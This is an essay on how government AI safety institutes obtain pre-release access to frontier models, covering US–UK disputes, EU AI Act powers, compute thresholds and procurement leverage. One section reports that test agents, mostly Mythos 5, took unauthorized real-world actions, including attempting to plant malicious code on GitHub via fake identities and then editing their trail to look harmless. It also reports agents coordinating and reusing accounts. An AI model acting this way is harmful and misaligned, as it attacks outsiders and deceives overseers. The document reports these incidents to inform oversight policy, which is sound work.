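On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was meant to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out."

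The policy did not keep every model from AISI, which had tested GPT-6 Astra about three weeks earlier. Perhaps the British got each model once the Americans had finished with it. That delay would have the same effect as a ban if the lab launched the model before AISI could test it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had already launched on 22 September.

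On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes and won back access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reports of the original request had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unclear whether Google DeepMind ever withheld access.

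### How much of this anyone confirmed

AISI almost certainly did not have access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said publicly that it had restricted the model to American organizations, and Stan reported that Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

The evidence for the White House's request is weaker but still fairly good. Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Since officials of both governments described the same request, it very probably happened.

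The Telegraph is the only source for the reversal. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, noted that neither Trump's representatives nor the two labs had immediately responded.

Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Butcher blames the White House's order, but he dates that order to September, and Anthropic launched the model on 1 September. Officials may have made an earlier, unreported request. Another possible reason is that Anthropic had paused all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after a serious incident at AISI and several others that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that these tests had resumed under new security conditions, which AISI may not have had time to meet before the launch. That would not explain why AISI also missed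 tests unrelated to hacking.

AISI has tested later models from both companies, which supports the Telegraph's report.

| Model | AISI's testing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | None before release | Anthropic's announcement and AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra (early September) | Before release | Cabinet Office, on the record |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September) | Reportedly none before release | Unnamed sources |
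| Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Probably before release | A section on AISI's testing in the system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Completed by 2 December | Press report of the results, which leaves the timing unclear |

The entry for Mythos 5.2 is an inference. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card two days after launch and listed its section on AISI. Labs normally publish a system card on release day, so the tests it describes have usually been run by then. For OpenAI, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest simulated network.

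METR, a private evaluator in Berkeley, had Mythos 5.2 much earlier. METR (2026) dates its observations on the model to 23 September, almost seven weeks before release and one day before Politico's story. If Politico was right, Anthropic was sharing an unreleased model with METR while the White House wanted the company to keep such models from an allied government.

### Why money and skill did not help

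Stan noted that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government AI body in the world. That funding made little difference because the US government had much more power over the labs. In June, it had used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, so an American lab had good reason to think that annoying the White House would do it more harm than disappointing the British government.

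To add this pressure to the earlier worked example, suppose that any deal with AISI would also cause the lab $3 million of trouble in Washington. With a skilled evaluator and a $2 million cost of refusal, the lab can gain at most $2.4 million from a deal, so it would refuse whatever AISI proposed. To change its mind, AISI would have to make its testing over 50% more valuable, or Britain would have to raise the cost of refusal above $2.6 million. Persuading Washington to drop the objection is simpler, and is apparently what Narayan did.

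Testers cannot lobby a foreign government in this way, so AISI depended on its ministers as well as on the labs. No public account describes what Britain offered in return, if anything. As far as is publicly known, the White House could repeat the request when the next model arrives.

The request had a defensible purpose. A model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers any system whose owners have not yet fixed them, and every extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. AISI had also just suffered a security failure. But AISI usually tests closed models on the lab's own servers, so the weights stay there. Delaying the tests also means the lab learns about the weaknesses AISI finds later, perhaps after launch.

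### Buying access like any other customer

Once a lab puts a model on sale, an evaluator can pay to use it without asking permission. AISI could have learned something even about Mythos 5.1 this way, by buying access to Fable 5.1 and trying to break its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards so that anyone can use it.

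It could not have measured the model's full hacking ability this way. Anthropic's public models come with classifiers that block requests to develop malware or write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. A successful jailbreak reveals something the model can do, but when a jailbreak fails, the tester can't tell whether the model was unable to help or a classifier blocked the request. A customer also works without the lab's engineers or its internal documents.

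A lab's terms of use may also forbid these tests. OpenAI switched off account bans for AISI's biological tests in 2025, which suggests that an ordinary customer asking the same questions would have been banned. A government could open accounts under false names, but a lab that found out would have reason to distrust the evaluator in every other test.

An evaluator that relies on buying access will also miss models that never go on general sale, such as Mythos 5.1 and those that labs keep for internal use.

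### Testing open-weight models

An evaluator can download an open-weight model and do almost anything with it. CAISI has tested mainly Chinese models this way, including GLM-5.2, and it worked with AISI on Kimi K3. Neither center needed the developer's agreement.

AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer open-weight model from the same Chinese company, Moonshot AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that Kimi and Mythos 5 performed about equally well on three new simulated networks. On one of these, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither finished the hardest network. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need a jailbreak.

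In some ways, testers get better conditions with an open-weight model than any lab has publicly agreed to give AISI:

- They can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot watch them. AISI's testers keep classified material out of models on a lab's servers, but this reason for caution disappears on a secure government machine.
- They can remove the safeguards themselves and keep the same version for as long as they like, so they can repeat a test when their methods improve.
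- They can decide when to publish, since they have signed nothing with the developer.

The main drawback is that the results come too late to change the release. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its safety limits. If AISI finds a dangerous ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, it can only tell companies and hospitals to improve their defenses.

These tests also leave out the leading American models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The results still give an evaluator some information about a lab that refuses access. If an open-weight model can now attack a network as well as Mythos 5, officials can reasonably assume that Anthropic's newer models can do at least as much. This is only a minimum estimate, and the newer models may be much more capable.

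### What AISI found in July 2026

AISI can also put pressure on labs by publishing its results. The events that followed its most awkward report of 2026 are the best available evidence of how publicity affects a relationship with a lab, though the labs had consented to the tests behind that report.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a routine hacking evaluation that AISI ran 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. The testers switched off the labs' hacking classifiers and gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

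They found 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

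Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3 percent). The comparison is rough because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it and that its own mistakes had contributed to the agents' behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system to monitor the runs in real time. These mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, because an agent sometimes acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

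*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* considerably weakens one possible defense of the model, that it thought the whole exercise was a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulated form. Mythos 5 often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

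### How labs and officials responded

Anthropic accepted the findings. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the company called for a wider discussion of how to test such agents safely. By the end of August, it had concluded that this incident and its own July incident reflected misaligned models as well as poor security. On 23 October, it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside AISI's follow-up.

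It also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should:

1. run hacking tests in a sealed environment, with no internet access by default;
2. have the model try to escape that environment, under close supervision, before the real test;
3. confirm that the task is solvable;
4. state in every prompt what the model may and may not do;
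5. monitor each run live and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

These rules are sensible, and AISI adopted several similar ones. In October AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But the rules also give Anthropic more influence over how a government tests its models. If AISI wants internet access for a test of an unreleased Claude model, it now has to work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably catch and stop a run that goes wrong.

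Some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise the models' power, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Record reported that disclosures from AISI and the labs had raised questions about liability and what companies should have to disclose. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Butcher reported that Narayan planned to require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. Neither measure was a response to AISI's report alone, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own.

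Apart from the timing, the evidence suggests that Anthropic was not punishing AISI for the report when it withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after publication. Anthropic's pause applied to all outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and the company had its own July incidents to worry about. The two organizations later coordinated their publications, and AISI's work appears in the Mythos 5.2 system card. OpenAI, whose model the report also named, gave AISI GPT-6 Astra within about a month. AISI's willingness to describe its own failures probably helped, since a report that blamed only the labs might have been received less well.

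### Naming labs that stay out

AISI could announce after each major launch whether it had tested the model beforehand, for how long, and with which safeguards removed. It would not need the lab's consent unless a confidentiality clause covered the fact of testing. In the bargaining model, these announcements would raise *S*, the harm that refusal does to a lab's reputation.

In September, the British government passed up an obvious chance to do this. When the Financial Times broke the story about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office praised its cooperation with Anthropic. That was probably prudent if ministers expected to need Anthropic's help to regain access, but it also meant that the company faced milder consequences than it might have.

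A regular list would strain the evaluator's relationship with labs less than an occasional complaint, because it would treat every lab alike and credit those that cooperated. But it could still lead readers to blame the wrong party. If the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, an entry with only the words "not tested" would have made the company look responsible for the government's decision. The list would need to include the lab's reason, or note that the lab had declined to give one.

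### Sharing the work

National institutes can divide up tests that none of them could staff alone. In one joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, while AISI led the hacking tests. The institutes mainly wanted to improve their methods, so the results revealed less about how dangerous any particular model was.

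In principle, cooperation could also protect an institute that loses access, since another institute could share its findings. This is straightforward with open-weight models. For an unreleased American model, the institute most likely to have access is the US Commerce Department's testing center. The White House, which asked labs to keep models from Britain, has growing influence over that center. The public terms of the center's agreements do not cover whether allied governments may see its results.

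Countries without a large institute are in a weaker position than Britain. Jones recalls that an earlier Mythos model prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, who feared that attackers could use it against the financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, thought it serious enough to need every finance minister's attention. Ministers need to know what a model can do before attackers use it against their banks, and they can learn this only from the lab, from their own tests, or from a government that chooses to share its findings.

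## Legal duties to give access and the computing thresholds that trigger them

A legislature can require labs to give an evaluator access that the evaluator would otherwise have to request. Such a law needs a rule for which companies it covers, since few people want it to apply to every university with a small language model. The usual rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply. If those duties include access, a lab above the threshold cannot legally refuse an evaluator's request, while a lab below it still can. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of access, while American laws with compute thresholds have mostly required reports.

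### Estimating training computation

Laws measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual estimate for a language model is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter during training takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only these "active" parameters.

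A model with 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than three times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but about a third of the usual US threshold of 10²⁶. The same model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the US threshold. For comparison, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵, 10,000 times that of GPT-2.

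Belfield argues for a compute threshold mainly because a lab can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards. A high threshold also spares smaller developers, because only a few companies can afford such large training runs.

Outsiders can't easily check the calculation because labs often keep the parameter and token counts secret. Belfield describes one proposal for catching undeclared training runs, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

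### What the EU can demand

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. This classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the dangers, and must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one.

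The Commission's powers over these developers are in four articles of the Act: *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must give its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | The information received is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
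| 93 | Tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently and had a chance to respond |

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model, above or below the threshold, to check whether its developer is obeying the Act. It can investigate systemic risks only in models that fall into the higher category.

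In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules on what access means. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and every level of access that the lab's own employees have. Each of three other provisions addresses something that British testers lacked or had to negotiate:

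- The Commission can make a lab switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity. AISI had to negotiate for a similar promise in 2023.
- It can set minimum speeds for the model's responses, so a lab could not quietly weaken a test by slowing it down.
- Before opening a formal case, it can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees preliminary evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

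Refusing access can be expensive. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3 percent of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Even a 1 percent chance of the maximum fine would cost Alphabet more than €90 million on average, compared with the $2 million cost of refusal in the earlier worked example. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a first refusal would probably cost much less than the maximum. (Christoph gives a lower cap of 1 percent for refusing access, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent cap to this too.)

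The EU's right of access is weaker on timing, because the Act does not require labs to submit every new model for government testing before release. To get access, the AI Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives, then give its reasons and set a deadline. If it waits for a compliance problem or a warning from its scientific panel, the model may already have been on sale for months. AISI has often seen models earlier than that, although it has no legal power to require access.

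### How the Commission has used its powers

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the detailed rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July, postponed some duties for other kinds of AI system but left these powers unchanged.

The AI Office had spent the previous year in voluntary talks with developers about how to comply. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough.

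The AI Office used the first of those powers within weeks. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Jordan Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) counted more than 30 recipients but dated the requests to 1 September. The August date is more likely, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first use of the new powers in August, citing the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen.

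The summer's break-ins by AI agents then gave the Commission a harder case. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

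OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Without a legal duty on the companies to give access, an evaluator would have had to accept the documents or ask again.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No public record shows that the AI Office has used Article 92 to demand access to a model, though it could do so without waiting for a formal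 investigation.

The companies have a plausible legal defense, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts told reporters in October that the Act might not cover them for that reason. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

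This dispute affects access as well as fines. If the lawyers are correct, the AI Office may have no right to examine a model that a company never sells. The company could then keep its most dangerous model for internal use and legally refuse to show it to anyone.

### What American law requires

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created a national reporting duty that lasted a little over a year. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Belfield groups its main requirements into four. Companies had to notify the government about the largest training runs, describe how they protected them, report large data centers and foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of their safety tests. Officials would have received a lab's test results but had no right to test the model themselves.

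Belfield saw these duties as first steps towards government approval of large training runs. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that imposed them. Labs have little reason to expect a duty to last if it rests only on a president's order.

California and New York have since passed laws of their own. Neither gives a public body the right to test a model.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report on each new model when they release it, including how far they involved outside evaluators. A company that involved none can comply by saying so. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large lab could easily afford.

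SB 53 does cover large developers' internal use of their own models, which the EU may not be able to regulate. These developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. The office at least learns that the lab has assessed such risks, but the lab writes the summary and the office can't examine the model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law in December 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Its duties begin in January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the state will set up an oversight office within its financial regulator. That office could become a useful source of information for CAISI, but the law does not make it a testing laboratory.

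### Federal bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than either state. It would create a compulsory testing program for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Daily fines suit a duty of access because, unlike a single fine, they make stalling more expensive the longer it continues.

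The bill would put this program in the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, rather than in the Commerce Department, where CAISI is based. CAISI could therefore lose influence, since AI companies would have less reason to give it voluntary access to their models if another agency could compel access.

A newer Senate bill would keep the work in the Commerce Department. According to Jordan Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the department on 24 September 2026, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

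The House bill to establish CAISSI in law has advanced further than legislation to mandate access, probably because it requires less of the labs. It would make the center's position more secure, but access to models would still depend on the labs' consent. The House bill and the two Senate bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

### Britain puts an international agreement first

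The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, its government has not introduced them. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that would include independent checks on AI.

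This order is defensible because most leading labs are American, and in September the White House interrupted British testing with a request to two companies. A British law would not have removed that pressure, and might have left the labs choosing between a British fine and the anger of their own government. An agreement that included the United States could prevent such conflicts.

Britain would not need a treaty to require access from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, or from any lab as a condition of selling in Britain. Waiting for one also weakens AISI, because a lab can be fairly confident that refusing access next month will not bring a British mandate soon. An agreement on principles might not give AISI access to anything, as the Bletchley statement showed.

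### How a capable model can fall below the line

All of these laws and bills are based on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more dangerous. That was a good first approximation, but a capable model can stay below the computing thresholds in several ways.

Ball put the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about 400 percent a year in 2025. Even if this means only a fourfold gain, a lab could match the example model's capabilities a year later with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10²⁵, and the new model would fall below the EU's threshold.

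A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability with much less computation. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 therefore also covered distilled versions of frontier models if their computation cost more than $5 million.

Ball observed that many thresholds predated "reasoning" models and would have missed them, even though they were clearly at the frontier. These models learn to solve problems step by step in a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning. Laws are less likely to miss such models if they count the computation used in every stage. The EU counts a model's cumulative training computation, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

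Thresholds based on training computation cannot count the computation a model uses after training. In AISI's tests, models got much better at hacking when they could use up to 50 million tokens per task. At about two operations per active parameter per token, producing that many tokens with the example model would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of the computation used to train it.

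In principle, a threshold set in training FLOP works well for models a lab keeps for internal use, because the lab trains a model before deciding whether to sell it. But a law can miss these models if its duties apply only once a model is sold, or if it exempts research, as the EU's may.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. Ball warned that as the frontier moves, a threshold set for today's best models will eventually cover ordinary ones from smaller companies that may lack the staff to comply. Raising the threshold would help those companies but leave more efficient models uncovered, and lowering it would do the reverse. No single number solves both problems, though the Commission can adjust the EU's threshold as algorithms and hardware change, according to Springlex's *Article 51*.

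The Act therefore also lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk by decision, whatever its training computation, according to the text of the article published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the estimated cost of training or the energy it used. The Commission has to notice a capable model before it can designate it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) doubted that designation would work smoothly, partly because the Commission was short of resources.

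These weaknesses matter less for testing the leading labs than for regulating the developers that follow them. LexisNexis noted that several flagship models had already passed the EU's computing threshold by early 2025, and a lab trying to build the best model has strong reason to keep spending on computing. Cheaper models that reach the same ability months later are the most likely to fall below the threshold. Many of those have open weights, so evaluators can test them without a legal right of access.

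### Thresholds based on capability, spending or size

Legislators could choose a different trigger, though each has a gap of its own.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The lab can calculate it in advance | It misses efficient and distilled models |
| Capability | It measures the danger more directly | Someone has to test the model first |
| Spending on a model | It can include data and later training, and auditors can check the accounts | A lab can divide the cost among several models |
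| Company size | It covers all of a company's models, including internal ones | A rich start-up may have no revenue |

A capability threshold is circular when the duty is to give access, even though it seems the most logical choice, because the evaluator needs the model to find out whether it has a right to it. Executive Order 14409, which uses a classified hacking benchmark, avoids this problem only because labs volunteer their models. If the order were mandatory, secrecy would also be a problem. As the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, the order contains no public definition of a covered model, and a court would be reluctant to punish a company for exceeding a threshold it could not see.

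A law could require the lab to run the first test itself and report the result. But the lab would control the evidence used to decide whether the evaluator gets access, and it could keep the score low by giving the model too few tokens.

Ball prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models. Labs update their models almost weekly, so a law that applies to one model soon raises the question of whether the latest version is still the same model. Rules for a company can cover all its public and internal models, its research practices and its security. They could also help evaluators learn about models and incidents that a lab has not announced, which is the knowledge they lack most.

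Revenue is a poor measure of size for deciding which AI companies should have legal duties. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a very capable model and sell nothing, which would keep it below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. A threshold based on annual spending on AI development would cover that start-up, and the spending would be hard to hide because companies already record it for investors and tax authorities.

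The best design probably combines these triggers. A company with high annual spending on AI would have to keep a complete register of its models, tests and incidents. Any company planning a training run above a compute threshold would have to notify the evaluator in advance. If tests by the lab or anyone else showed signs of a dangerous ability, the evaluator would gain a right to deeper access. This would limit the intrusive duties to a few models at a time while applying the less burdensome ones widely.

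### Objections to compulsory access

Labs object that compulsory testing would delay their releases, but that risk depends on the law. EU law normally causes no delay because it doesn't require approval before release, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make taking part in testing a condition of release. A fixed testing window would limit the delay, especially if the lab could release the model when the window closed. A duty that covers every competitor also hurts each lab less than a voluntary test that only some accept, because no rival can gain time by skipping it, although competitors in countries without such a law still could.

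Leaks are a more serious worry, because an evaluator with a copy of the weights becomes another target for thieves. AISI's failures last summer showed that even a respected public body can lose control of a test. The EU's rules require outside experts to keep the material secure and confidential, but switching off the lab's logs of the evaluators' work makes a theft harder to detect. An evaluator could reduce this risk by working on the lab's premises and asking for a copy of the weights only for tests it can't run there.

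A third objection is that labs will share less with an evaluator that can punish them. AISI's testers currently hear about weaknesses that no law requires a lab to reveal. A company that expected a fine would send lawyers to its meetings with the testers and answer only the questions it had to.

The EU's own rules lend some support to this. A company that voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a formal case agrees that the Commission may show them to the outside lawyers and technical experts of the company under investigation. These advisers must keep the contents confidential, but a lab might still hesitate to volunteer evidence that a rival's advisers could read.

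Two rules can soften the effect. The Commission must take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine, and it can close a case by making promised safety measures legally binding. Separating the testers from the enforcers would help more. A British law could give AISI a right of access but leave penalties to a different regulator, and could bar that regulator from using against a lab any weakness the lab had reported voluntarily and fixed promptly. Labs would still have a reason to be frank with the testers, but would face a penalty if they refused access altogether.

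The inadequate documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, also suggest that labs are not candid now, though the objection assumes they are. Losing some goodwill would hurt evaluators, but they have less of it to lose than the objection implies.

Conflict between governments may be the hardest problem to solve. American export controls could forbid a lab to send its weights to Brussels while EU law required it to. Testing on the lab's own computers in the United States might satisfy both laws, if the US government allowed EU evaluators to visit.

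### A right of access without enough staff

The AI Office has stronger powers than AISI but fewer people to use them. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, less than half the number of technical staff at AISI. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

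The Commission can hire outside experts to run evaluations on its behalf. It appointed 60 independent specialists to its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). But few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them have worked for a lab or been paid by one. EU rules require the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This sensibly guards against regulatory capture, but it will disadvantage some of the private evaluators who know the labs' systems best.

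An office that can examine only a few models may still influence how other labs behave, because labs do not know which models it will choose. Suppose a lab could save €20 million by giving the office a misleading account of its safety tests. If the office checks one account in ten and detects half of the false ones it checks, the lab has a 5 percent chance of being caught. Only a fine above €400 million would then make lying unprofitable. The 3 percent cap allows such a fine only if the lab's annual turnover exceeds about €13 billion. A company with a turnover below €500 million would face a fine of at most €15 million, which at a 5 percent chance of being caught is an expected loss of €750,000.

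The arithmetic leaves out the damage to a lab's reputation, which could be larger than the fine. Even so, a small office could probably deter the largest companies with occasional checks, but it would have to check ambitious start-ups much more often. Fines also deter less if officials never impose them, as with the American fines for reporting clinical trial results late.

Deterrence helps mainly with honesty and access. Finding a jailbreak or testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen still takes skilled testers and time. With fewer than 30 people, CAISSI could make little use of a right to inspect every frontier model in depth. At first, it would gain more from a right to see the register and receive advance notice of new models, which would help it choose the two or three most worth its time.

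## Procurement conditions and other pressure from the state

A government can also put pressure on labs as a customer. Under a procurement condition, an agency buys AI models only from labs that meet a requirement, such as letting an evaluator test each model before release. A lab can legally refuse, but it then loses sales to that agency.

A purchasing condition works well against stalling. A lab can drag out talks about voluntary testing and launch its model in the meantime. If an agency will not buy the model until the test is complete, the delay costs the lab money. Similarly, drug companies that registered their trials late lost the chance to publish the results in leading medical journals.

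An agency could buy only models whose labs had given the evaluator enough access, meaning the right versions, enough days before release and enough tokens. A contracting officer could check most of that against a list. Requiring models to pass a test would be simpler but worse, because a pass would not mean much while the science of evaluation is so weak.

### When a lab would accept

A condition works if the contract, plus the other sales that depend on it, is worth more to the lab than compliance costs. Sales overstate what the lab would lose, since serving customers also costs money, so the comparison should use profit:

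(*G* + *L*) × *m* > *C*

Here *G* is the lab's yearly sales to the government, *L* is the other sales it would lose along with them, *m* is the profit on each dollar of sales, and *C* is the yearly cost of giving access.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's later lawsuit. That averages at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $16.3 billion in revenue shown in Anthropic's stock market filing.

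A contract can lead to sales much larger than the contract itself. The design company Figma built AI features on Claude and sells them to federal agencies. It warned investors that a government ban on Anthropic could hurt its own sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Anthropic told the California court that a full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars."

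Suppose a lab keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales as profit and launches four major models a year (both figures are invented). The table adds the profit at stake to the $2 million cost of refusal in the earlier example with a skilled evaluator.

| Yearly sales at stake | Profit at stake per launch | Depth of access (Nash solution) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.42 |
| $100 million, the Pentagon agreement alone | $7.5 million | 0.71 |
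| $2.1 billion, with $2 billion of other sales | About $158 million | 1 (everything) |

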